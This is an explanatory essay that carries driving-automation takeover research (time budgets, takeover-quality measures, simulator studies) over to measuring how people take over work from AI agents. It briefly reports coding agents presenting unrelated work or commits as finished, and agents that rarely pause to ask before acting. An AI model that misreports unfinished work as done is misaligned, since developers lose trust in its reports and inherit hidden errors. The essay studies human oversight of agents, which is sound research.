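# What automated-driving research suggests for measuring how well people take over tasks from AI agents

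## Taking over from a car and taking over from an AI agent

A takeover happens when an unfinished task passes from an automated system to a person, who then acts on it directly. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, know takeovers best from cars that drive themselves part of the time. Studies of these takeovers became much more common from about 2010. They measure how long a driver takes to respond to a warning and how well the person drives afterward.

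Takeovers now happen in programming and office work too. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as editing files or operating a browser. People often have to finish or repair what an agent began. Whether the driving measures make sense for these takeovers depends on how similar the two situations are.

### Conditional driving automation

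SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Takeover research mostly concerns Level 3, conditional driving automation. The CCAM Taxonomy, an EU-funded glossary, reproduces SAE's definition in *Level 3* (2025). The system performs the entire driving task under specified conditions, and a person is expected to respond when it issues a request. Until then the driver may watch a film. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user", someone who is qualified to drive and receptive to requests and to evident failures of the vehicle. Levels 4 and 5 don't depend on such a person, according to the CCAM Taxonomy's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025).

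The CCAM Taxonomy's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) includes an SAE example of a takeover. A car using an automated-driving feature built for congested freeways reaches emergency crews who are sending all traffic to the exit after a serious crash. The car issues a request to take over, and the person in the driver's seat starts driving.

Few people have taken over from a Level 3 system in a car of their own. Mercedes-Benz sold the only certified one in the United States, and Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Mercedes and BMW are now retreating from the technology because of its cost and weak demand, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving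 To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* notes that the successor Mercedes is bringing to American roads is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise. Researchers rely heavily on driving simulators, where response times can differ substantially from those in real cars.

### From the request to settled manual driving

A takeover request is a signal from the automated system that a person must resume control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, calls this a "transition demand". The system must keep driving while the request is active and escalate the warning within four seconds. The driver takes over by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance from where the driver is looking. If the driver does nothing, the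 system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" and stops the car. It normally waits at least ten seconds after the request before beginning the manoeuvre, but may begin at once after a severe failure.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, put 57 drivers through the whole sequence in a simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h along a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task. Between 30 and 60 seconds into the ride, three beeps and a message on the windshield alerted the driver to take over because of a collision ahead, seven seconds away at the car's current speed. The driver stopped the memory task, took control, moved into the left lane, passed the obstacle, returned to the right lane, steadied the car, and gave control back to the automation, a step called the handback.

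The seven seconds are the time budget, the time between a takeover request and the moment the system can no longer cope. Response time is the share of it that passes before the driver's first deliberate action; driving papers usually call it takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, note that researchers generally recognize a deliberate action by a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. Whatever time is left they call the takeover buffer:

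time budget = response time + takeover buffer

At 100 km/h, a car covers about 194 metres in seven seconds. The review cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean response times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A driver who takes the average time travels about 76 metres before responding, which leaves a little over four seconds for the evasive manoeuvre and any slack.

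Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take over, and Mercedes gave its drivers ten. Researchers' recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because their scenarios, speeds and drivers differed. Drivers are more likely to overreact in haste when the budget is short, but when it is very long they may mistake an early request for a false alarm. In the simulator study, buffers of about five to six seconds were associated with the best safety and comfort.

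Drivers take some time to settle into manual driving after they first move the wheel. *When Context Dominates* describes a takeover as a complex cognitive and physical process. The distinction matters in practice because a driver can be steering within two seconds and still not know what is in the next lane.

### What an AI agent does

A coding agent, the kind of AI agent most people meet first, is a large language model that can make "tool calls", which are actions such as reading a file, editing it, or running a command on the computer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to have their work logged. The sessions contain about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine tool calls per prompt. An agent typically starts by reading and searching, then changes files and builds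 the program. The longest turns last almost an hour.

A person who steps in therefore receives partly finished work along with its side effects, such as altered files, commands that have already run, and perhaps a message already sent. Unlike a car approaching an obstacle, the work can often wait, and many takeovers from agents have no time budget in the driving sense.

How closely people watch an AI agent varies, much as it does between Level 2 and Level 3 driving. By default, the coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files, which keeps the user supervising. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Other users stop approving each action. The Decoder, reporting on a study by Anthropic, says new users approve everything automatically in about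 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom. These users are in roughly the position of a Level 3 driver watching a film, but without the regulation that applies to Level 3 driving.

### Four ways a task reaches a person

An agent may request help without handing over the task. Microsoft's Copilot Studio has a preview feature that lets an agent operating a computer email a designated reviewer when it needs confirmation or more information. Suppose the agent is filling in an order form and its instructions contain no delivery date. The reviewer gets an email with a box for the date and a link to the agent's activity, and the run stays paused until the reviewer answers. If the reviewer enters a date, the agent carries on with the form. The reviewer would be taking over if they opened the form and completed it themselves.

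An AI agent's request for a person to step in resembles a car's takeover request, but it comes with a much weaker guarantee. The United Nations regulation requires a lane-keeping system to recognize every situation in which it must return control to the driver. Microsoft warns that its agent's requests may not appear when a person would want a pause, may appear when no pause is needed, and should not serve as a safety fail-safe.

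Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents rarely stop for clarification. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, that Claude Code pauses to ask more often than people interrupt it, because people rarely interrupt it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says that about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user at least once. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of developers wanted the agent to consult them before it altered code that was security-sensitive, critical or already in production, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous.

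Often the person interrupts the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picked a location filter from a drop-down menu before it had completed the product search. The user has to notice the mistake without any signal and stop the agent. In the same developer survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mostly because it had strayed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. The 12 experienced users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) wanted to see more than the final outcome of the execution, and to correct the execution in finer steps. Both the survey and the interviews rely on people's own accounts of what they do and want.

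Logs give a firmer count of something slightly different. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, with corrections, rejections or reports of failure. Someone who pushes back usually tells the agent to try again, so the larger figure measures friction rather than the rate of takeovers.

A person may also receive work that the agent wrongly presents as finished. When Baumann and colleagues inspected the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, they found agents that had produced work or commits (saved sets of changes to a program) entirely unrelated to the request. The developer then has to undo the unwanted change and still do the original task. Because the agent doesn't ask the developer to take over, the takeover begins only when the developer notices the problem, which may be much later.

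Finally, the agent may become unavailable. The nearest documented case is again Microsoft's. If nobody answers the email about the delivery date, the run stays paused and then stops automatically at a stated timeout. A reviewer who reads the email the next morning has an unfinished order and no agent working on it. A Level 3 car also stops if its driver doesn't respond, but the regulation requires it to stop in the way that best reduces the risk, whereas an agent's run may end with the form half filled in.

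### What CowCorpus recorded

There are few direct records of people acting in the middle of an agent's task. One is CowCorpus, a dataset that Guo and colleagues published in February 2026. They asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with the help of a browsing agent, and recorded all 400 tasks. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each participant chose the other ten. Participants could pause the agent, act in its place and let it resume.

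The paper reports 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. The human total may be unreliable, because the paper's averages of 1.6 human steps in a standard task and 0.9 in a freely chosen one imply only about 500 over 400 tasks. The averages for the agent come close to its stated total. Based on the paper's averages, people did a modest share of the work, taking about 24 of the 117 seconds in a standard task.

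Participants gave three kinds of reasons for stepping in. Some stepped in because the agent had made an error or was stuck repeating a useless action. Others did so because the agent had gone against a preference, sometimes one they had never stated. For example, someone might realize they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choose another. People also took over when the agent couldn't handle part of a website, such as a captcha or an awkward menu, or took control early to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

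To describe when people intervene, Guo and colleagues treat each unbroken run of human steps as one intervention. For a user u, let |τ| be the number of steps in a task τ, by agent and human together, and I(τ) the number of interventions in it. Summed over all of that user's tasks, the intervention frequency is

frequency(u) = Σ I(τ) / Σ |τ|

For the handback rate, each intervention e receives a value b(e), which is 1 if the agent takes at least one further action afterwards and 0 if the human keeps control to the end:

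handback(u) = Σ b(e) / Σ I(τ)

In a ten-step task, for example, the agent might perform steps 1 to 4, the person steps 5 and 6, the agent steps 7 to 9, and the person step 10. The person intervenes twice in ten steps, so the intervention frequency is 0.2. The agent resumes after one of the two interventions, so the handback rate is 0.5. The other two measures are the ratio of human to agent steps (here 3 to 7) and the average position of the human steps within the task.

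The authors then sorted the 20 users into four groups with a clustering algorithm:

- "Takeover" users intervened seldom and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.
- "Hands-on" users intervened often, also rather late, and passed control back and forth.
- "Hands-off" users let the agent run almost without interference.
- "Collaborative" users stepped in selectively and earlier, and consistently returned control.

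The "Takeover" label is narrower than the term in driving research, where a driver who soon hands control back has still taken over. The groups are also small. The 20 participants were split into four clusters, an average of five people each, and the data prepared for training the models included only 11 intervention steps from the "Takeover" group. The patterns are useful for describing these participants but are weak evidence of how common each style is.

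None of the four measures shows whether an intervention was right. In the ten-step example, the frequency and handback rate are the same whether the user removed a wrong filter or a correct one at steps 5 and 6. A high handback rate may mean that the user fixed the problem quickly, or that the user missed it and let the agent continue. The models that Guo and colleagues trained on the data have the same limit. They are trained to predict when a user will step in, so when a user overlooks an error, that moment is treated as one that needed no intervention. Sixteen people rated an agent with such a model 36.8% higher on average than the earlier version, but these ratings are evidence about their experience and don't show whether they intervened well.

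*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) divides measures of a driver's performance into takeover time and takeover quality, which is how well the driver controls the car after taking over. *When Context Dominates* (2026) also treats the timing and quality of a transition as separate challenges. For a car, measures of quality can start with the distance to the next vehicle and the force on the brakes. There are no such readings when a person takes over a half-edited program or a half-completed order from an AI agent, so an evaluator has to decide what to score after the person acts.

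## What driving studies measure after a takeover

*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021), a paper on predicting how drivers will behave in a takeover, follows an ISO standard in defining takeover quality as the quality of the driver's intervention after resuming manual control. The definition doesn't specify what makes an intervention good, so researchers have used dozens of different measurements. Most of these come from people in driving simulators, and none of the experiments in this section involved an AI agent.

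*Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles* (Gold and Bengler, 2014) recommends always assessing takeover time and quality together, because a driver may steer, brake or accelerate after misjudging the situation.

### Six kinds of measure

Measures of takeover quality fall into six groups, based on what they represent. For example, a collision is a result, while a violent swerve is a sign of how the driver reached a result.

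| What it stands for | Typical measure | Unit or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Collisions after the takeover request | Number of collisions |
| Margin | Shortest time to collision | Seconds |
| Force of control | Highest acceleration after the request | Metres per second squared (m/s²) |
| Steadiness | Deviation from the centre of the lane | Metres |
| Choice of manoeuvre | Whether the driver brakes, steers or does both, and checks the next lane first | Categories, with the share of drivers in each |
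| Expert rating | An observer's judgement of the takeover | Points on a rating scale |

Collisions matter most, but counting them is a coarse way to compare drivers, because everyone who avoids the obstacle gets the same score. The other groups of measures show differences among those drivers.

Time to collision expresses how close a driver came to crashing:

time to collision = distance to the obstacle / closing speed

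Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed. It is two seconds for a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stationary truck 50 metres away. Researchers usually record the lowest value between the takeover request and the end of the manoeuvre. When there is nothing to hit, some use the time until the car would cross the edge of its lane.

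Acceleration is a measure of force because braking and turning both draw on the limited grip of the tyres. Researchers can combine the two:

total acceleration = √(braking² + sideways²)

A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² while swerving at 3 m/s² has a combined acceleration of 5 m/s². As this total approaches the limit of the tyres' grip, the car becomes unstable. Researchers also measure how fast the driver turns the steering wheel and how often the driver reverses its direction, since a driver who keeps correcting is not controlling the car smoothly.

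Researchers most often measure steadiness by the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane, which describes how much the car wanders. Others use the average distance from the centre of the lane. The two measures can give different results. A driver who stays exactly 30 centimetres left of the centre has a standard deviation of zero but an average distance of 30 centimetres.

A good choice of manoeuvre is harder to define than a steady line. Gold and Bengler give needless braking and choosing the wrong lane as signs of poor quality, but caution that deciding which manoeuvre was appropriate is complex and can involve ethical questions. Another approach, mentioned in *Your Interface, Your Control*, is to compare the car's path with an ideal trajectory, but somebody still has to decide what that trajectory is.

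An expert can consider the whole scene, including things no sensor records. Pakdamanian and colleagues list expert assessment and drivers' reports of their own experience as subjective measures of takeover quality. The closest scale they describe is for a related judgement, how ready the driver is to take over. Deo and Trivedi had observers watch recordings from inside the car and rate this readiness on a five-point scale.

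The groups can also rank the same two drivers in opposite orders. Suppose both are travelling at 90 km/h and start to brake 100 metres from a stationary car, with a time to collision of four seconds. One brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 39 metres. The time to collision never falls below four seconds, because the car's speed falls proportionally faster than the remaining distance. The other brakes at 3.5 m/s² and stops after 89 metres, and the time to collision drops to about 2.5 seconds. The first driver keeps a larger safety margin but brakes more than twice as hard.

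Liang and colleagues report in their 2026 review that one team treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a high-quality takeover, but another team objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is unnatural and uncomfortable.

### Faster responses and worse driving

In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared a short time budget for taking over with a longer one. A person is out of the loop when they have not been following the task and so don't know its state well. To take drivers out of the loop, the researchers gave them a visually demanding task on a screen and told them that the automation was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it issued a takeover request.

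The 32 participants, all BMW employees, rode in a simulator at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane freeway. After about 14 minutes on average, a vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash it had hidden, and the car issued its takeover request. The crash was then five seconds (about 167 metres) ahead for half of the participants and seven seconds (about 233 metres) ahead for the other half. The middle lane was empty, so drivers could steer around the obstacle. The researchers left out four people who had noticed the crash in a way that changed their reaction, leaving 15 drivers with five seconds and 13 with seven.

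Drivers with the shorter budget responded sooner. On average, they began to brake after 2.06 seconds, compared with 3.10 seconds in the other group, and began to steer after 2.27 seconds, compared with 3.65. The mean time to whichever action came first was 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one, according to Liang and colleagues' review. Drivers with the longer budget therefore used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds before acting and kept the remaining 1.2 for the manoeuvre.

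Ranking the groups by response time alone would have put the five-second group first, but its drivers did worse in several respects. More of them braked, although the empty lane made braking unnecessary. Three stopped completely without need or swerved onto the hard shoulder. They also checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often. Only a minority in either group looked over the shoulder before changing lanes, so drivers in both groups could have hit a car in their blind spot.

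The evidence from peak acceleration is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Mean peak acceleration was 6.81 m/s² with five seconds and 5.67 m/s² with seven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.419). The claim that the shorter budget lowered quality therefore depends on the braking, the checks and the needless stops, which Gold and colleagues counted in small groups and did not test for significance.

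The difference was clearer between these drivers and people who had been driving manually when they came upon the same crash. The manual drivers' peak accelerations averaged 2.89 m/s² with a five-second budget and 1.78 m/s² with seven seconds, and both differed significantly from the automated groups' averages. Drivers who took over with a seven-second budget had about 4.1 seconds left when they first acted, slightly more than the roughly 3.8 seconds manual drivers had left with a five-second budget (excluding one person who acted before the crash came into view). The takeover drivers' peak acceleration was still about twice as high.

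The time budget in the experiment changed both how quickly drivers took over and how well they drove. The results therefore show what happens when people have to hurry, but they don't establish that the quicker of two drivers with the same budget will usually drive worse.

### Equal speed and different quality

Two experiments at Daimler looked more closely at what a quick response consists of. In the earlier one, *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) analysed 89 drivers who had to deal with a broken-down vehicle in their lane while a convoy blocked the lane beside them. They grouped the drivers by how they had divided their gaze between the road and another task during the automated ride. The drivers with the riskiest gaze habits intervened late and more often chose an inappropriate response, yet they got ready to act as quickly as everyone else. The researchers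 concluded that takeover time depends mainly on thinking, and much less on moving the hands and feet.

Zeeb and colleagues followed this up in *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016). They analysed data from 79 drivers. During the automated ride, 68 of them answered an email, read a news article or watched a video, and the other 11 had no task. In the main test, the lane markings faded on a curve and the car gave the driver four seconds to take over. As soon as the automation switched off, a gust of wind pushed the car to the left for ten seconds, and the driver had to steer against it.

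The groups did not differ significantly in how soon they put their hands on the wheel, but they did differ in how well they then held the lane. Over the ten seconds of wind, drivers without a task averaged 0.20 metres from the centre, compared with 0.28 for the news readers and 0.29 for the video watchers. The news readers also had higher sideways acceleration, at 0.25 m/s² compared with 0.20. These differences are small in absolute terms, and nobody had an accident.

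However, the groups may have differed in how long they took to act deliberately, rather than just touch the wheel. The difference in time until the automation switched off was close to significant (p = .06), and more than a third of all drivers let the four seconds run out, which may have hidden a delay. Among those who acted within the four seconds, video watchers took 3.02 seconds and drivers without a task took 1.86, a significant difference. The experiment is good evidence that the time to reach the wheel can miss a loss of quality, but it is less clear that the time to a deliberate action would have missed it too.

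Drivers in the email group did not do significantly worse than the control group on any measure in this test, although participants rated email the most distracting of the three tasks, at 15.8 on a scale from 0 to 20. They rated video the least distracting, at 10.1. Researchers relying on these ratings would have expected the wrong group to struggle. However, the control group had only 11 people, so the experiment could detect only large effects, and the email task may have done some harm that went unnoticed.

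In another of the four takeovers on the same drive, the car slowed down before a construction site, and 10% of drivers intervened before it issued any request. Among drivers with no other task, 36% did so. Response time from the request made no sense for these drivers, so the researchers used the distance to the end of the lane instead in that situation.

Speed and quality sometimes decline together. In *Why is steering not the same as braking?*, a later experiment by Zeeb and colleagues with 95 drivers, some participants held a tablet while others used one mounted in the car. Holding the tablet slowed reactions and worsened takeovers. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite a study by Louw and others in which time and quality appeared to be independent, and suggest that differences in time budgets may explain why researchers disagree. The relationship seems to depend on how the task interferes with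 the takeover. Holding a tablet delays the movement itself, while a news article may distract drivers without occupying their hands.

### No standard set of measures

Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (2021), reviewed 71 papers published between 2009 and early 2020. They included a paper only if it reported at least one objective measure of takeover quality and one of takeover time. They sorted the quality measures by physical quantity into five groups: margins of time or distance, speed, position in the lane, steering, and braking.

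The most common measure appeared in fewer than half of the papers. Nineteen used the standard deviation of lane position, 17 used the shortest time to collision, and seven counted collisions. The papers also calculated measures with the same name in different ways. For example, the shortest time to collision depends on when the measurement period starts and ends.

The same problem affects response time. Cao and colleagues found that researchers agreed on when to start timing but used ten different definitions of when to stop. One study stopped when the steering wheel had turned a quarter of a degree, and another when it had turned eight degrees. Some papers used "reaction time" to mean the time until the driver began a manoeuvre, while another used it to mean the time until the driver's hands touched the wheel. Two experiments could therefore report different reaction times for identical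 behaviour.

Five years later, Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, but still no generally accepted criterion. They count the driver's experience of the takeover, including comfort and workload, as part of the outcome, though earlier reviews had mostly left it out. Their list also includes several measures of speed, such as the time until the driver's hands are on the wheel or feet are on the pedals. They acknowledge that other researchers treat these as takeover time, but they classify them as outcomes because studies used them to judge the efficiency and quality of the takeover. A quality score can therefore include response speed, and such a score can't be used to test whether fast responses lead to good driving.

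What researchers measure affects the advice they give carmakers. Liang and colleagues describe two studies of how much time drivers need to take over. In one, researchers wanted takeovers to be both safe and efficient, and judged a time budget of ten seconds acceptable. In the other, researchers asked elderly drivers about their experience, and the drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The studies also had different participants, so both results may be correct, but neither can serve as a general standard for how much time is enough.

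DeepTake takes the opposite approach to a list of 38 indicators and reduces quality to one number. The system is a neural network that uses eye movements, heart rate, sweating, questionnaire answers and data from the car to predict how a takeover will go. To train it, the researchers needed to label takeovers as low, medium or high in quality. Their simulated road had lanes 3.5 metres wide, and they sorted the takeovers by how far the car moved sideways:

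- Below 3.5 metres, the quality was "low", because the car had stayed in its lane.
- From 3.5 to 7 metres it was "high", because the car had moved over by one lane.
- Above 7 and up to 10 metres it was "medium", because the driver had avoided the obstacle but gone too far.

The rule suits the situation it was designed for, in which an obstacle blocks the lane and the driver has to swerve around it without drifting into traffic farther away. But it gives a "low" label to a driver who brakes gently and stops behind the obstacle, and a "high" label to one who moves over a single lane without checking the mirror. Each participant's 45 events also included 18 false alarms. Staying in the lane is normally the right response when there is no obstacle, but the rule as stated would label that "low" as well.

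Pakdamanian and colleagues report that DeepTake predicted takeover quality with 83% accuracy, using data from 17 people. "Quality" here meant which of three distance ranges a car would fall into. The result doesn't show whether the system could predict a safe margin, smooth braking or a sensible choice of manoeuvre, which the word also covers.

### The argument for using these measures with AI agents

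Driving researchers began to score what people do after a takeover because timing the takeover alone gave them too little information. It seems reasonable to score people who take over from an AI agent in a similar way, on what they do with the task as well as how soon they start.

1. *Speed does not stand in for quality.* If the people who responded fastest also reliably did the best work, an evaluator could record response times and stop there. The premise is that the two can come apart when a person takes over from an agent, as they did for drivers with a five-second budget. For example, one developer might start editing within seconds and delete code that worked, while another might read for ten minutes and then correct a single line.

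2. *A right intervention can be recognised.* In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, the middle lane was empty, so the researchers could treat a full stop in front of the crash as unnecessary. An evaluator of agent takeovers needs some comparable basis for saying that a person should have kept one change, reversed another or left everything alone.

3. *The person can see the state inherited.* The inherited state is everything the person receives at the takeover: finished work, errors, open steps, and effects already produced outside the task. A driver who looks up can see the obstacle and, with a glance in the mirror and over the shoulder, the traffic behind. When the necessary information is available, a bad decision says something about the person's performance. When it is missing, the same score may mostly reflect what the system failed to show.

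4. *Performance settles and consequences appear within the period observed.* Zeeb and colleagues could judge how drivers handled the wind from ten seconds of driving. Some researchers also measure stabilization time, the time from the takeover until performance stays within a stated range of normal. Both methods assume that the evaluator is still watching when the person has settled down and when any damage comes to light.

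5. *A fair comparison condition exists.* A peak acceleration of 5.67 m/s² is hard to interpret until one knows that manual drivers in the same situation averaged 1.78. For an agent takeover, the evaluator likewise needs to know how well people would have done under suitable conditions without the takeover. Testing the same person twice brings its own difficulty. Gold and Bengler found that drivers improved the second time they met a similar situation, even when it looked slightly different.

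Without the first premise, there would be little reason to measure quality. The other four concern whether an evaluator can measure it and interpret the result. They don't all have to hold equally for every task. For instance, a person's correction to an order form may be easy to judge as right or wrong, even if the customer won't discover a mistake until the parcel arrives.

### The objection from aviation

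Driving researchers also had to decide how much to borrow from aviation. Pilots had worked with automation long before drivers did, and aviation researchers had already written extensively about what happens when people must take back control. Gold and Bengler argued that aviation results transfer to the road only to a very limited extent. They cited differences in the variety of users, the density of surrounding objects, the complexity of the task and the time pressure, among others, and concluded that researchers had to do basic research on driving itself.

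They kept some ideas from elsewhere. The same paper cites Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which warned that the human role becomes more important as a system becomes more automated. Gold and colleagues also started from automation effects already known in aviation. They took over the suspicion that people perform worse after being out of the loop, then ran an experiment to find out whether it held for drivers, how large the effect was, and how it changed with the time available.

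The objection applies at least as strongly to borrowing from driving studies. Drivers vary more than pilots do, but they have all passed a driving test, whereas using an AI agent requires no licence, and the person who takes over may be a professional programmer or someone buying toothpaste. A set of files or an order form has no direct equivalent of surrounding traffic. The tasks range from filling in a missing date to working on a large program that the user didn't write, and there may be no time pressure.

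Because of these differences, the numbers from driving studies can't be copied to agent tasks. There is no reason to expect seven seconds to be a meaningful time budget for someone repairing a program, or taking over from an agent to degrade performance as much as taking over on a freeway does. A threshold such as two degrees of steering has no counterpart until someone defines what counts as a deliberate action on the task. Even for driving, Gold and Bengler wanted experiments in real vehicles to check whether the simulator results would hold on the road.

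The categories behind the numbers are easier to reuse for AI agents than the numbers themselves. An evaluator can ask whether a person caused damage, how close they came to causing it, whether they used more force than necessary and whether they chose a suitable response. Each category needs a measure that fits the new task, along with evidence from people who take over from AI agents. Because of the aviation objection, success in driving studies cannot establish the five premises for agents, though the objection doesn't refute any of them.

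## Response time when the task comes from an AI agent

It is harder to test whether response time is a good measure of takeover quality with an AI agent than with a car. Driving researchers agreed on when to start timing, but the starting point is unclear when the task comes from an AI agent. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to time before testing whether faster people took over better.

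### Starting and stopping the clock

Most driving experiments measure response time from the takeover request. Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents rarely stop to ask for help, and people often step in without a request. An evaluator could measure from the agent's mistake instead, but the mistake may be days old when somebody discovers it. Suppose an agent breaks a program on Monday, and a developer discovers the fault on Thursday and starts repairing it five minutes later. The response time is five minutes if measured from the discovery and three days if measured from the mistake.

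The recordings by Guo and colleagues showed that people sometimes intervene when the agent hasn't made a mistake. A shopper who discovers a preference only when the agent goes against it wasn't slow to notice a problem, because there was no problem before then.

The end of the interval is just as uncertain. A driver's first deliberate action changes the car's speed or direction, but a person's first click after an agent fails may only open a file or scroll through the agent's log. Reading first is sensible, but it doesn't change the state of the task. If timing stops at the first click, someone who then reads for ten minutes gets the same response time as someone who immediately starts deleting files.

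A more useful endpoint is the first corrective action, when the person first tries to change the work or its effects. Restoring a deleted line, removing a wrong filter and cancelling an order all count, but opening the order to look at it doesn't. This rule serves the same purpose as the threshold of two degrees of steering in a car, and the evaluator has to set it before the experiment.

### Three intervals

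The time between an agent's fault and a person's first attempt to repair it has three parts:

- **Fault to notice** runs from the agent's mistake until the person becomes aware that something is wrong.
- **Notice to stop** runs from that moment until the agent has stopped acting.
- **Stop to correction** runs from there to the first corrective action.

Suppose an agent is updating the checkout page of an online shop, and at 10:00 it changes how the page rounds prices. The developer notices a total that is one cent too high at 10:40 and stops the agent at 10:41. She then reads through the changes for 12 minutes and restores the old rounding at 10:53. Her response time is one minute if measured from noticing the error to her first deliberate action, but 53 minutes if measured over the whole episode.

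Each interval depends on different things. How long a fault goes unnoticed depends on how closely the person was watching and whether the agent displayed anything unusual. The time taken to stop the agent depends largely on the controls, such as whether a stop button also halts commands that are already running. The time before the first correction depends on how much the person has to find out and how careful they are. Adding the three together would count the 40 minutes against the developer, even though there may have been nothing to see during that time.

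Some intervals are also harder to measure than others. A log normally records when the agent stopped and when the person changed something. An experimenter who plants a fault knows when it occurred, but somebody has to work out afterwards when a natural fault occurred. There is no record of when the person noticed the fault unless they mention it. Often the first sign that they noticed is that they press the stop button, and then the evaluator can report only the first two intervals together. If the agent had already finished, there is no middle interval.

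### Requested and self-chosen takeovers

Driving researchers have also had to assess takeovers that happen without a request. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) compared takeovers that the car requested with takeovers that drivers chose to begin. The study recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Response times for the requested takeovers averaged 2.63 seconds. The study didn't report response times for the self-chosen ones, because there was no request to measure from. It assessed both kinds by how the car moved in the four seconds after the switch to manual driving.

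Drivers were steadier in takeovers they chose to make than in requested ones. On an index of unsteady sideways movement, where lower is better, their first chosen takeovers averaged 0.10, compared with 0.17 for requested ones. On a similar index of uneven acceleration, the averages were 0.84 and 1.45. However, a request also meant that the driver had to get around an obstacle. Swerving past a crashed car involves more sideways movement and braking than taking the wheel on a clear road, whoever began the takeover, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of the obstacle.

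Ansar and Farooq's analysis shows how easily speed can become the definition of a good takeover. Their participants knew they would have to take over, so the researchers multiplied the average response time by 1.35 to estimate how long a surprised driver would need, which gave 3.55 seconds. They then left out the drives that ended in a crash and classed any response slower than that as unsafe. Drivers who had been through a change of control before were more likely to take over "safely", which means they responded sooner, not necessarily that they drove better.

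A person who steps in on an AI agent does so without being asked, like a driver who chooses to take over, but often because something has gone wrong, as in a requested takeover. Ansar and Farooq acknowledge that a driver may have to take over without a request, but their experiment covered only voluntary takeovers. It left out the combination of a real fault and no request, which is common with AI agents. Evaluators can still use the study's approach of scoring what happens after the person takes control, which doesn't require a request to time from.

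The acceleration index also fell with practice, from 0.84 to 0.68 and then 0.59 over successive self-chosen takeovers, although the later averages come from only 37 and 14 takeovers. Drivers reported a higher mental workload with each further takeover. An evaluator who tests the same person repeatedly with an AI agent should allow for these changes, as well as the practice effect that Gold and Bengler found.

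### Finding errors faster without finding more of them

The best evidence on people's speed and accuracy with AI agents comes mostly from people checking an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three studies used Magentic-UI, an interface that displays a browsing agent's steps as text and screenshots.

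The first study came closest to a takeover. Participants ran three tasks at once and could take control of the agent's browser at any point, although the researchers scored the joint result rather than each intervention. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway, so there was no correction to time.

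The aquarium task also shows why it can be hard to say when a fault occurred. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. Whether the agent had made a mistake, and at which step, depended on which price the participant wanted.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text explanation of the answer with links to screenshots, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 65% of the time with the list, 52% with the linked text and 39% with the flowchart. They took about nine minutes per wrong answer with the list, seven with the flowchart and five with the linked text. Accuracy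 did not consistently rise with time, since participants took longer with the flowchart than with the linked text but were less accurate. Neither the times nor the percentages are cleanly comparable, because each summary had its own set of tasks and participants talked through their thinking as they worked.

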